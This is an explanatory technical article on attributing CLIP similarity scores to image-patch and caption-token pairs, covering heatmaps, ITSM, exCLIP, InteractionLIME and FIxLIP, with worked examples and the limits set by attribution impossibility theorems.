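# Linking image regions to caption words in CLIP similarity scores

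## How CLIP scores an image against a caption

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a family of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. A CLIP model takes an image and a piece of text and returns a single score for how well they match. People use this score to search photographs by description and to classify images by comparing them with category names. The score alone doesn't show how the model arrived at it. For example, a photograph of an elephant and a white bird may score well against a caption that mentions both, whether or not the model matched each animal with its name. Cross-modal attribution methods divide the score among pairs, each made of one part of the image and one part of the caption, to show which regions contributed together with which words.

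Current multimodal language models also use CLIP-like models as vision encoders. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an encoder that starts from the published weights of SigLIP 2, a CLIP-like family from Google DeepMind, and *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) joins SigLIP 2 to language models of three sizes. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* that the encoder determines what visual information the language model receives.

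### From pixels and words to one number

CLIP is a dual encoder, with separate networks for images and text that exchange no information until both have processed their inputs. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* and tried two designs for the image network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer. The vision transformer suits attribution well because it starts by cutting the image into a grid of square patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 49 patches in ViT-B/32, where each patch is 32 pixels wide, and 196 in ViT-B/16. Every patch can then draw on information from every other patch, and the network finally condenses the grid into a single vector.

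CLIP splits the caption into tokens, which are words or word fragments from a vocabulary of about 49,000. The text encoder adds a marker at each end of the caption and uses the vector at the closing marker to represent the whole text. It uses the closing marker because each token can draw only on the tokens before it, and only that marker comes after all the others.

A linear projection then maps each of the two vectors into a shared embedding space, that is, a space in which images and texts have the same number of coordinates and a comparison makes sense. The comparison is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. With g(a) for the embedding of image a and h(b) for the embedding of caption b, the CLIP score is

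s = g(a) · h(b) / ( ‖g(a)‖ ‖h(b)‖ )

The division removes the effect of the vectors' lengths, so the score depends only on their directions and lies between −1 and 1. Some published maps use a different scale. For example, *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) explains the score multiplied by a constant that the model learned in training, roughly 100 for CLIP.

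Because the encoders are separate, a search engine can compute its image embeddings once, store them, and compare them with any later query. The separation also makes attribution difficult. The image encoder processes the elephant photograph in the same way whatever the caption is, and image patches never interact with caption tokens inside the model. CLIP therefore contains no table of patch-word matches, and these have to be inferred from the behaviour of the two encoders.

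### Training on whole pairs

Radford and colleagues collected 400 million image-text pairs from public sources on the internet. To cover many subjects, they searched for texts containing one of 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. Nobody marked objects in the images. The researchers first tried training a transformer language model to predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned to recognise the categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection, three times more slowly than a simpler baseline that predicted only which words occurred, regardless of order. They then switched to an easier task, "predicting only which text as a whole is paired with which image", which made learning another four times more efficient.

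During training, CLIP scores every image in a batch of N image-caption pairs against every caption, which gives an N × N table with the true pairs on its diagonal. For each image, the training loss treats the N captions as the options of a multiple-choice question and penalises the model when the true caption does not score highest. It does the same for each caption over the N images, and averages the two results. Training therefore pushes the N scores on the diagonal up and the other N² − N down. Radford and colleagues used a batch size of 32,768, so a single step covers more than a billion pairings.

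This procedure doesn't refer to any place in the image or any particular word. The loss depends only on the finished scores, so it doesn't matter which features a model used to rank the captions correctly. Recognising elephants helps a model pick out captions about elephants among 32,768 candidates, which gives some reason to expect links between words and things to form as a by-product. But any other feature that helps identify the right caption is just as good. The pressure to learn these links is probably weakest for things that nearly always appear together. If almost every tennis racket on the web appears with a tennis court, confusing the two will increase the loss in few batches. Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions* that contrastive training may not give enough guidance to separate such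 objects.

These remarks apply only partly to SigLIP 2. Its main loss still concerns whole images and whole texts, but it treats each pairing in the batch as a separate yes-or-no classification instead of one option among many. In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) combined this loss with a second one. During training, they attached a text decoder to the patch representations and had it predict the box coordinates for a given phrase and the phrase for a given box. An automatic detector, not people, produced the boxes by searching for phrases taken from the captions. The released models do not include the decoder, but their encoders were still trained with information about which regions go with which words. If SigLIP 2's interaction maps look well grounded, they are therefore weak evidence of what training on whole image-text pairs achieves alone.

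### Heatmaps and interaction maps

Once both embeddings are scaled to length 1, the score is s = Σₖ gₖ(a) hₖ(b), where each term multiplies coordinate k of the image embedding by the same coordinate of the caption embedding. A patch's effect on the score therefore always depends on the caption's values in the coordinates that the patch changes.

If the image embedding were a sum of one vector uᵢ per patch, and the caption embedding a sum of one vector vⱼ per token, the score would be s = Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢ · vⱼ, with one term for each patch-token pair. The table of these terms is called the interaction map, or second-order attribution, and its entries can be positive or negative. Real encoders are not additive in this way, because patches exchange information and the layers are nonlinear, so the table has to be estimated with methods such as exCLIP, which uses gradients, and FIxLIP, which hides parts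 of the input.

Most older explanation methods for CLIP give a first-order attribution instead, with one value per patch or one value per token. The patch values can be drawn over the image as a heatmap, but they don't show which patches are linked to which tokens. Baniecki and colleagues give an example with an image of an elephant and a small white bird, and a caption that names both. In the first-order attribution, the patch with the highest value is the one that contains the bird, and the token with the highest value is "elephant". Someone who had only these two results could conclude that the model took the bird for an elephant. In the interaction map for the same input, "elephant" has positive links with all the patches that show the elephant, while "white" and "bird" have links with the one patch that shows the bird. The bird's patch may have the highest value in the heatmap because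 the elephant's contribution is spread over many patches, and the model could do without any single one of them.

No refinement of the heatmap would fix this, as a small calculation shows. The two maps below use invented numbers, in hundredths of the CLIP score.

| Invented map | Image region | "elephant" | "bird" | Total for region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words linked to their own animals | Elephant patches | 20 | −3 | 17 |
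| | Bird patch | −3 | 14 | 11 |
| Words largely crossed | Elephant patches | 6 | 11 | 17 |
| | Bird patch | 11 | 0 | 11 |

Both maps add up to a score of 0.28. Both give 17 to the elephant patches and 11 to the bird patch, and 17 to the word "elephant" and 11 to "bird". They are therefore identical as heatmaps, even though the model has matched words with things in one and mostly has not in the other. The totals can always be computed from the table, but the table cannot be recovered from the totals. Baniecki and colleagues prove a version of the first of these claims for FIxLIP, in which the first-order value of a patch is its separate effect plus a weighted sum of all its pair values.

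Their experiments support this. They combined four ImageNet pictures into one image, wrote captions naming one to four of the objects, and measured what share of an explanation's total weight had the right sign in the right place. Random values would score 0.25. Grad-ECLIP, a recent first-order method, fell from 0.68 with one named object to 0.28 with four, while the highest-scoring variant of FIxLIP stayed between 0.82 and 0.86. These scores don't show that Grad-ECLIP is a poor first-order method, because the test requires information that a first-order map cannot represent.

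A first-order map shows which parts of the image the score for the whole caption depends on or, on the text side, which words affect the score most. If a photograph scores highly because of a watermark in the corner, a good heatmap will show it. When the text is a single category name, the two types of map are nearly the same, and in the test with one named object, Grad-ECLIP's 0.68 was not far below exCLIP's 0.73. Heatmaps also take less computation. First-order methods need about a second per input, whereas Baniecki and colleagues ran FIxLIP with up to about two million masked image-caption combinations per explanation. A heatmap made by scoring the image against "bird" alone may not hold for that word inside the sentence, because "bird" alone is a different caption with a different embedding.

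### What a high value can mean

An interaction map can fail in faithfulness or in grounding, and the two failures are largely unrelated. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes, whether or not it looks plausible to people. Grounding means matching a word with the image region that shows the thing it names. Some specialised models learn grounding directly from examples in which people have marked the region for each phrase. The question for CLIP is whether it learned grounding without such examples.

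We need to check separately whether the map reports the model's computation correctly and whether that computation is grounding. A method that outlined the most conspicuous object in every image would produce attractive maps but reveal nothing about the model. A map can also accurately show a bad strategy. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) used a pairwise attribution method to investigate why CLIP gives similar embeddings to two photographs of garbage trucks. The map highlighted a printed logo in the corner of both pictures, not the trucks. They then trained a classifier on CLIP's image representations to distinguish eight kinds of truck, and pasted a logo onto every test image. Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, as one would expect if the map was right, so the result is evidence that the map was faithful and the model's strategy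 was unsound. The drop was moderate, so the classifier must also have used other features. Because the method compared two images without a caption, the result is evidence about CLIP's image encoder and not directly about links between patches and words.

Moeller and colleagues warn that their image-caption attributions are approximations and are not guaranteed to be faithful. They also compute them on intermediate layers, where a patch's representation already contains information from the rest of the image. A high value at the position of the racket may therefore partly reflect the court around it.

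Even if a map is entirely faithful, a high value for a word and a patch on the right object has at least three possible explanations. People tend to assume that the model recognised the object. For example, the patch shows part of an elephant, and the image encoder represents it in a way that agrees with the word "elephant".

An image region can also be linked to a caption word because the object's name, or something close to it, is written there. A model that can read signs, labels, logos and watermarks can use them to match an image to its caption without recognizing the object. In one of the maps of Baniecki and colleagues, the strongest link joins the caption token "doll" to a patch with the printed word "dollar". The two words are related only in spelling, so object recognition cannot explain the link. Training on web data would encourage this kind of matching wherever captions repeat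 words visible in the image. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) examines such captions, which it calls parrot captions. Kauffmann and colleagues give a similar reason for the logos: text and faces often help to identify the right caption. Two other models in their comparison, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, which learn from images without captions, relied on the garbage truck itself.

The remaining explanation is that the patch contains a cue that usually accompanies the word. Moeller and colleagues looked at cases where less than a fifth of the attribution for a named object fell inside the box that people had drawn around it, about 200 image-caption pairs for each of three models. They sorted these failures by hand and found that roughly half of them came from scenes whose contents tend to occur together, such as sports grounds, bathrooms and offices. This share probably understates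 the problem, because a cue inside the box, such as a rider's saddle for the word "horse", would have counted as a success.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. A stop sign is an object, a printed word and part of a street scene, all within a patch or two, and a map cannot show detail smaller than a patch. But each explanation implies a different result when someone alters the image. If the model relied on the printed word, the value should drop sharply when the letters are removed and the object stays. If it relied on the surroundings, the value should fall when they change, and images with the same surroundings but no object should produce a similar value. If it recognized the object, the value should hold up under both changes.

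## Deriving a patch-by-token map from gradients

The simplest interaction map uses only vectors that the two encoders already produce. A vision transformer's last layer outputs one vector for each patch and one for the class token, an extra position that starts with no image content and collects information from the patches layer by layer. CLIP projects only the class token's vector into the shared embedding space, where it becomes the image embedding. In *Exploring Visual Explanations for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) applied the same projection to the patch vectors, scaled them to length 1 and compared each one with the text embedding. They called the result the Image-Text Similarity Map (ITSM). In the version that Moeller and colleagues tested, every caption token also has a projected vector. The entry for patch i and token j is pᵢ · tⱼ, the dot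 product of their vectors. Computing the whole table takes one pass through each encoder.

Li and colleagues found that in these maps, background patches matched the text better than the patches that showed the object, in both vision transformers and convolutional networks. *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2023) describes the same inversion, along with noisy high values. Li and colleagues proposed inverting the map by subtracting each normalised value from 1, and report that the result agreed much better with hand-drawn object outlines.

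CLIP's training gives little reason to expect these products to mean much. In a vision transformer, the image affects the scores used in the loss only through the class token's final vector. The final patch vectors are unused, so replacing them with random numbers would leave every CLIP score unchanged. Two models could therefore agree on every score and still have opposite ITSMs. Training never adjusted a patch's final vector to agree with a word, although the last layer applies the same weights to the class token and the patches, so their outputs probably resemble each other somewhat. The final vectors of the caption's words are also unused, because CLIP uses only the vector at the end-of-text token.

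Li and colleagues also tested what happens when the score is computed from the patch vectors. They froze CLIP, added a new pair of projections, and trained these with different ways of pooling the patch vectors into one. With average pooling, the maps stayed inverted. The score is then the mean of the patch-text products (apart from the scaling to length 1), so training constrains only that mean. If background and object cover equal areas, products of 0.4 on the background and 0.2 on the object give the same mean as the reverse. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value of each coordinate over all patches, gave the object higher values than the background. Using DINO as the image encoder did not help, although its attention follows objects much better than CLIP's. Li and colleagues think that averaging shifts features between foreground and background, but they leave open why CLIP is more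 sensitive to this than models trained on images alone.

Their evaluation measured agreement with human-drawn outlines, which tests grounding. The argument based on unused vectors concerns faithfulness, and it applies equally to an ITSM that looks right.

### From four scores to one table

The gradient method exCLIP avoids this problem because it starts from the score and works backwards. Let f(a, b) = Σₖ gₖ(a) hₖ(b) be the CLIP score of image a and caption b, with the scaling to length 1 counted as part of each encoder. Moeller and colleagues choose two reference inputs that should carry no information. The reference image r_a is black, and the reference text r_b is a fixed-length sequence of padding tokens, the filler that brings short captions up to a standard length. They then combine four scores:

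D = f(a, b) − f(r_a, b) − f(a, r_b) + f(r_a, r_b)

The difference f(a, b) − f(r_a, b) is what the image adds to the score when the caption is present, and f(a, r_b) − f(r_a, r_b) is what it adds when the text is only padding. D is the first difference minus the second, which leaves the part of the image's effect that depends on the caption. Statisticians use the same contrast to measure the interaction between two treatments. For a dual encoder, D simplifies to (g(a) − g(r_a)) · (h(b) − h(r_b)), the dot product of the changes in the image and text embeddings.

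To divide D among parts of the inputs, Moeller and colleagues rewrite it as an integral. Any difference between two values of a smooth function equals the integral of its slope along a path between them. They apply this once to the caption and once to the image:

D = Σᵢ Σⱼ ∫∫ ∂²f(x, y) / ∂xᵢ∂yⱼ dxᵢ dyⱼ

Here x goes from the black image to the real one, and y goes from the padding to the real caption. The mixed derivative measures how much a small change in caption feature j alters the similarity score's sensitivity to image feature i. It is zero if the two features affect the score independently.

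In a dual encoder, g depends only on the image and h only on the caption, so the mixed derivative is a sum of products, Σₖ (∂gₖ/∂xᵢ)(∂hₖ/∂yⱼ), and the double integral splits into two single ones. The split works only for dual encoders, because in a model whose patches and tokens attend to each other, each factor would depend on both inputs. With 50 steps along each path, the split also reduces the computation from derivatives at 2,500 combinations of image and caption points to derivatives at 50 points per encoder.

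There are many paths from a black image to a photograph. Moeller and colleagues take the straight line x(α) = r_a + α(a − r_a), with α running from 0 to 1, as in integrated gradients, an older method for models with one input. On a straight line, the integral for feature i becomes the feature's total change, (a − r_a)ᵢ, times its average slope along the way. The table of slopes, with a row for each embedding coordinate k and a column for each input feature i, is the encoder's Jacobian. Its average over the path is the integrated Jacobian:

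Jᵃₖᵢ ≈ (1/N) Σₙ ∂gₖ(x(n/N)) / ∂xᵢ,  n = 1, …, N

The caption has its own integrated Jacobian Jᵇ, and multiplying everything together gives the contribution of each pair of features:

A_ij = (a − r_a)ᵢ (Σₖ Jᵃₖᵢ Jᵇₖⱼ) (b − r_b)ⱼ

The entries of A sum to D, except for the error from approximating the integral with N steps. This error shrinks to zero as N grows.

So far, i and j each index a single number within a patch or token vector. In ViT-B/16, each of the 196 patches is a vector of 768 numbers inside the encoder, and each token is a vector of 512. A ten-token caption would therefore give about 770 million feature pairs. Because contributions add, summing all those that belong to the same patch and token leaves 1,960 entries, one per patch-token pair.

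Reordering the sums makes the result easier to understand. For each patch p, multiplying the total change in each feature by the matching column of the integrated Jacobian and adding the results gives a vector uₚ in the shared embedding space. The same procedure gives a vector vₜ for each token t, and the map's entry for the pair is uₚ · vₜ. The vectors uₚ add up to g(a) − g(r_a), and the vectors vₜ add up to h(b) − h(r_b). Real encoders do not produce embeddings that are sums of patch or token vectors, but exCLIP writes the changes in the embeddings as such sums. ITSM also multiplies a patch vector by a token vector, but its vectors do not have to add up to anything CLIP uses.

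A user can add up the table's columns for the tokens in a phrase such as "the surfboard" and draw the result over the image. The user can also add up the rows for an image region to see which words contributed to the score together with that region. Moeller and colleagues had earlier developed the approach for pairs of sentences, and it works for two captions, two images, or one of each. It requires no retraining or changes to the model.

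### Interaction-CAM as the one-step case

A user in a hurry might take a single step, N = 1, and set both references to zero. The average slope then becomes the slope at the real input, and the formula shrinks to

aᵢ (Σₖ ∂gₖ/∂aᵢ · ∂hₖ/∂bⱼ) bⱼ

Moeller and colleagues show this reduction and call the result equivalent to Interaction-CAM, an earlier gradient method. They also note that one step is the worst possible approximation of the integral. The made-up function g(x) = 2x − x² illustrates the error. It rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, where its slope is zero. The whole change of 1 is due to x, but the one-step method uses only the slope at x = 1, so it assigns x nothing. With 50 steps, the average slope is 0.98. Networks often behave like this function, because slightly increasing a feature that has already had its full effect no longer changes the output.

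The one-step formula is only loosely equivalent to Interaction-CAM, which Sammani, Joukovsky and Deligiannis (2022) introduced in *Visualizing and Understanding Contrastive Learning*. Interaction-CAM was designed for models that compare two images, and it gives each image its own heatmap instead of a table of pairs. For each feature channel, it reduces each image's activations to a single number, for example by averaging, and multiplies the two numbers, so that a channel counts only if both images activate it. It then multiplies this product by a second term, which measures how well the channel's gradients in one image agree with the gradients in the other and keeps only the best match over all channels. Finally, it sets negative weights to zero. The one-step formula has no pooled activations or search for a best match, and it keeps negative values. Moeller and colleagues report that exCLIP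 does better than Interaction-CAM in deletion tests and in the pointing game, which is good evidence that the extra integration steps help but weaker evidence about the method Sammani and colleagues designed.

### The part of the score outside the map

The entries of an exCLIP map add up to D, but the score that people want to explain is f(a, b). Moeller and colleagues get from D to f(a, b) by assuming that the three scores involving a reference input are close to zero. An invented example shows what happens if they are not. Its image has one cat patch and one dog patch, and its caption has the tokens "cat" and "dog".

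| Invented map | "cat" | "dog" | Total for patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat patch | 0.12 | −0.03 | 0.09 |
| Dog patch | −0.02 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Total for token | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.17 |

Suppose the image and caption score 0.31 together, the black image scores 0.16 against the caption, the real image scores 0.15 against the padding, and the black image scores 0.17 against the padding. Then D = 0.31 − 0.16 − 0.15 + 0.17 = 0.17, which matches the total of the map. The map decomposes D exactly, but it accounts for only 0.17 of the 0.31 score. A user who divided the cat entry by the score would conclude that the match between the cat and its name supplied 39% of the score, but the entry is 71% of D, the quantity the map divides up.

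The remaining 0.14 is the sum of three parts. Two blank inputs score 0.17, adding only the caption changes this by −0.01, and adding only the image changes it by −0.02. Nearly all of the 0.14 is therefore a constant that any pair would receive, so it seems right to leave it out of a map of word-region links.

But the part of the score that the map leaves out can matter. Suppose the map, the score of 0.31 and the blank score of 0.17 stay the same, but the black image scores 0.26 against the caption and the real image scores 0.05 against the padding. D is still 0.17, but the caption now scores 0.09 above the blank score even with the black image. That would give it an advantage over other captions that is unrelated to the picture, and the map would not show it.

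Moeller and colleagues do not report measured values for the three reference scores, and CLIP's training gives no reason to expect them to be near zero. The loss only compares scores within a batch, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing, and negative scores for unrelated pairs are no better than moderately positive ones if the gap to the true caption's score is the same. With the levels in the example, the loss would already be low. If the true caption scored 0.31 and all 32,767 others scored 0.16, the model, with its learned multiplier of roughly 100, would give the true caption a probability of about 99%.

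Measuring the reference scores for any input takes three extra comparisons, and it would be good practice to publish these scores with the map. Comparing the map's total with D checks the numerical integration, and comparing D with f(a, b) checks the assumption about the references. A map can pass the first check and fail the second badly.

The choice of reference also affects the map. Suppose, in the first version of the example, we replace the black image with a grey one that scores 0.20 against the caption and still 0.17 against the padding. D falls to 0.13, so the entries must change, although the model and the photograph are the same. A black reference causes a particular problem when attributing to pixels. Each pixel's contribution contains the factor (a − r_a)ᵢ, its difference from the reference, so a black pixel always receives exactly zero. For a black cat on snow, the map could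 give credit only to the cat's edges and surroundings. exCLIP mostly avoids this problem because Moeller and colleagues interpolate between vectors inside the encoder instead of attributing to pixels. At that level, a dark patch of a real photograph generally differs from a patch of an all-black image. However, working inside the encoder has its own drawbacks.

### Positions in a late layer

Moeller and colleagues attribute to the second-last hidden representation of each encoder, using 50 integration steps. Attributing to the raw input is possible, but they say it takes a great deal of computation. By the second-last layer, information has passed between patches many times, so an entry for "racket" describes the vector at a patch's position and not necessarily the pixels under it. In principle, an encoder could copy all its information about the racket to a patch of empty sky. exCLIP would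 then highlight the sky, which would be correct as a description of the last part of the network.

On the caption side, information passes only from earlier tokens to later ones. In "a white bird", the vector at "bird" may contain information from "white", so a strong entry for "bird" could partly reflect a match with the colour. The entry for "white" cannot pick up a match with "bird" in this way. When an adjective and its noun both have strong links to the same patch, the adjective's link is therefore cleaner evidence about a single word.

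Using the last layer would be worse, because CLIP reads only the class token there. The gradients at all patch positions are zero, so the entire contribution would fall on the class token. One layer earlier, the patches still affect the score because the class token takes in information from them once more. But the class token also carries forward its own vector, which contains what it gathered in all the previous layers. A full exCLIP table for ViT-B/16 therefore needs 197 rows, one for each patch and one for the class token. It also needs columns for the caption's opening and closing markers.

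Moeller and colleagues do not discuss how they handle the contributions on these positions. Their map has one value for each combination of image row, image column and caption token, which leaves no place for the class token. If they drop its row, the visible entries no longer add up to D. The shortfall could be large, since the encoders assemble their summaries at the class token and the closing marker. Suppose that D is 0.17 again and that pairs involving a special position account for 0.10 of it. The visible patches and words would then explain only 0.07 of a score of 0.31. A user can detect this by comparing the sum of the visible entries with D, using enough steps to make the integration error negligible. Any remaining gap must come from the special positions.

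The maps can still be useful for finding objects. If the vector at the racket's position still mostly describes the racket, the heatmap will be approximately right, and the pointing game tests whether strong values end up in the right place. But when a value is misplaced, the model may have relied on the wrong content, or it may have relied on the right object and stored information about it at another position.

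### Contributions and the effects of changes

Even an exact map with a well-chosen reference does not show how the score would change if the image were slightly different. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that no attribution method that is both complete and linear can determine this in general. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at the reference (or its average output, if there are several references). It is linear if, for a model that is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature receives the attribution it would receive if its own function were the whole model. Both properties sound desirable, and integrated gradients has them, as does SHAP, a popular method based on a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players.

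The idea behind the proof can be shown with a single feature. Completeness fixes that feature's attribution at f(x) − f(r), the difference between the model's output at the input and at the reference, but does not constrain the curve in between. Suppose that f is 0 at the reference and 0.12 at the input. The feature's attribution is then 0.12 whether f is rising, falling or flat near the input. Conversely, two models can behave identically near the input and receive different attributions because they differ near the reference. Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to many features. For any behaviour near the input and any attribution value, they construct a model that has both.

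They state the theorem in terms of a statistical test. A user wants to decide between two hypotheses about how the model responds to a feature near the input, for example that it ignores the feature or that it reacts to it, and sees only the attribution. The test's specificity is the chance of correctly keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and its sensitivity is the chance of correctly rejecting it when the second is true, each taken for the worst model that fits. For every complete and linear method and every test,

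specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss meets the bound exactly. The proof assumes that the reference lies outside the range of changes the user asks about, and that the family of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside this range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second assumption, but linear models do not, and attributions do give the right answer for them.

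The theorem therefore rules out two common ways of reading a map. A positive attribution doesn't guarantee that strengthening the feature would raise the score, and an attribution of zero doesn't guarantee that the model ignores the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of a watermark on an X-ray, which a user may want to confirm the model isn't using. The same problem arises with a logo or caption text in a web photograph.

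Bilodeau and colleagues wrote about attributions to the features of one input, not to pairs across two inputs, but their argument carries over to exCLIP, at least in outline. If we fix one token, and with it the vector vₜ, the token's column in the map is exactly what integrated gradients would give for a model that takes the image and returns g(x) · vₜ. A heatmap for a single word is therefore a complete and linear attribution for a network with one input, so the argument applies to it even though it is part of a larger table.

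How much this matters depends on whether trained networks resemble the awkward cases in the proof. For a very simple family of curves, Bilodeau and colleagues show that the sign of the attribution disagrees with the direction of the slope for between a quarter and a half of the models. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and used the attributions to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP stayed close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and two other local methods did clearly better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did much better than guessing on the three image datasets. The image experiments are a harsh test because the features were single pixels, which may barely affect a prediction. The networks were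 also small image classifiers. An exCLIP entry covers a whole patch, so the experiments are a reason for caution about it, but they don't show that it would do equally badly.

The theorem also doesn't make the map false, because the entries still add up to D, which is a real quantity. Nor does the theorem cover replacing a feature with the reference itself, since it requires the reference to lie outside the range of changes. But completeness doesn't determine the effect of that replacement either when features interact. Suppose a model returns x₁ · x₂, with both features at 1 and the reference at 0. Integrated gradients gives each feature 0.5, but removing either one lowers the output by 1. Similarly, if two patches each show half of a clock and the encoder needs both halves to recognise it, their entries will understate the effect of covering one patch. The entries will overstate that effect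 if either half is enough.

Moeller and colleagues cite these theorems when discussing the limits of their method, and advise particular caution about "counterfactual conclusions about the importance of individual features". They defend the maps on empirical grounds, as useful evidence of which parts of an image and a caption correspond. This seems fair, provided that the evidence comes from tests and not from the derivation.

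Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on altered inputs. This method comes with a guarantee, but it can require many runs. Their example tests whether a model reacts to small changes in ten watermark pixels. If the model's output cannot change faster than its input, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect a real reaction more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. Many questions about CLIP need far fewer. For example, to test whether a photograph's score depends on a watermark, someone can paint out the watermark and score the picture again. An exCLIP map is most useful before this test, for choosing which edits to try.

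## Estimating a patch-by-token map by masking inputs

Another way to build an interaction map uses only the similarity scores that CLIP outputs. A program hides some of the patches and tokens, scores the rest, and repeats this for many selections. It then fits a simple formula that predicts the score from which patches and tokens are visible. The formula has a coefficient for each patch-token pair, and these coefficients form the map.

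exCLIP assigns values to vectors in a late layer, where a patch's position may already hold information from elsewhere in the image. Masking changes the pixels before the encoder has passed anything between patches, so an entry for a patch of sky does concern that part of the photograph. But the map now depends on which selections the program tries and on what it puts in place of the hidden parts.

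### InteractionLIME and its shortage of scores

Joukovsky, Sammani and Deligiannis (2023), in *Model-agnostic visual explanations via approximate bilinear models*, introduced InteractionLIME. It extends LIME, an older method that imitates a complicated model in the neighbourhood of one input with a much simpler one, called a surrogate. For an image and a caption, the surrogate is

φ(x, y) = c + Σᵢ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xᵢ yⱼ

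where xᵢ is 1 if patch i is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and yⱼ does the same for token j. The formula is bilinear, which means that it is linear in the patches when the tokens stay fixed, and the other way round. The coefficient Wᵢⱼ counts only when both patch i and token j are visible, and the table W is the interaction map.

Moeller and colleagues could not find code for the method, so they wrote their own version. It replaces hidden patches with the mean over the image and hidden tokens with the padding token. They drew 1,000 masked image-caption pairs, hiding each patch and token with probability 0.3, and chose W and c to minimise the squared difference between the surrogate and the CLIP score. They weighted each pair by the average of two cosine similarities, one between the masked and original images and one between the masked and original captions, so pairs closer to the original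 counted more.

In deletion and insertion tests, this version ranked caption tokens about as well as exCLIP, but ranked image patches hardly better than chance. Moeller and colleagues suspect this is because a caption has about 10 tokens and an image about 200 patches. The size of W supports this explanation. With 196 patches and 10 tokens, W has 1,960 entries, which 1,000 scores cannot determine. Many different tables would fit the scores equally well, so the result depends on the optimiser's settings. This may also be why they found that the method needed extensive tuning to converge. The total for each token is easier to estimate because there are only ten totals.

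More samples would help with this problem, but the surrogate also has no terms for individual patches or tokens. Suppose one patch raises the score by 0.07 regardless of the caption, and nothing else affects the score. The surrogate can represent this effect only through patch-token pairs. With ten tokens, each visible 70% of the time, and ignoring the similarity weights, the best fit gives the patch an interaction of about 0.009 with every token. The map would then show ten weak links between the patch and unrelated words.

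### The masking game in FIxLIP

FIxLIP, the method of Baniecki and colleagues, includes the missing terms. It treats all the patches and tokens as players in a cooperative game, a mathematical model that assigns a value to every group of players. Here a group M is the set of visible patches and tokens, and its value ν(M) is the model's score when everything outside M is hidden.

To hide a patch, Baniecki and colleagues set its pixels to zero after the usual colour normalisation, which makes it roughly mid-grey. To hide a token, they switch it off in the text encoder's attention mask, so that no other token can attend to it. The caption's start and end markers and the padding are not players and are never masked. The score of a completely masked pair could in principle depend on caption length, but Baniecki and colleagues found it nearly constant.

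FIxLIP then approximates the game with a formula made of a constant, a term for each single part and a term for each pair:

ν̂(M) = e₀ + Σᵢ eᵢ + Σᵢⱼ eᵢⱼ

The first sum is over the parts in M, and the second is over the pairs in M, which can be two patches, two tokens, or a patch and a token. A word that raises the score with almost any picture can therefore have a large single term without spurious links to patches, and two patches that show the same thing can have a negative term between them. The interaction map consists of the terms for patch-token pairs.

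The method chooses the terms that minimise a weighted sum of squared errors over all possible masks of the n parts:

F_p = Σ_M p^|M| (1 − p)^(n − |M|) (ν(M) − ν̂(M))²

Here |M| is the number of visible parts. A mask's weight is its probability when each part is visible independently with probability p. Baniecki and colleagues call the weighted error p-faithfulness, so smaller values are better despite the name.

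Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, had already worked out what the pair terms of such a fit are. Their work generalises the Banzhaf index, a measure of how much power a player has in a cooperative game. They showed that the best-fitting pair term, the weighted Banzhaf interaction, is an average of

ν(T with i and j) − ν(T with i) − ν(T with j) + ν(T)

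over all sets T of other visible parts, where each other part belongs to T with probability p. This is the same contrast between four scores as the quantity D that exCLIP divides up, except that it adds one patch and one token to a partly visible background instead of adding a whole image and a whole caption to blank inputs. At p = 0.5, every background counts equally and the result is the ordinary Banzhaf interaction.

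FIxLIP explains the similarity score after it has been multiplied by a learned scale factor. This factor is about 100 for CLIP, 117 for the original SigLIP and 112 for SigLIP 2, so anyone comparing raw map values between models should first divide each model's values by its factor.

### What p changes

An invented game with three players illustrates how the choice of p affects the map. The players are a word and two patches, A and B, that show the same object. The score is 0.15 unless the word and at least one patch are visible. It is 0.25 with the word and one patch, and 0.27 with the word and both patches.

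The interaction between patch A and the word is 0.25 − 0.15 − 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.10 when B is hidden. It falls to 0.27 − 0.15 − 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.02 when B is visible, because B already supplies most of what A could add. The weighted average, (1 − p) × 0.10 + p × 0.02, is 0.076 at p = 0.3 and 0.044 at p = 0.7.

The fitted formulas also differ in where they are accurate:

| Visible parts | Actual score | Formula at p = 0.3 | Formula at p = 0.7 |
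|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.150 | 0.148 | 0.123 |
| Any one part | 0.150 | 0.155 | 0.162 |
| Both patches | 0.150 | 0.138 | 0.145 |
| Word and one patch | 0.250 | 0.238 | 0.245 |
| All three | 0.270 | 0.297 | 0.272 |

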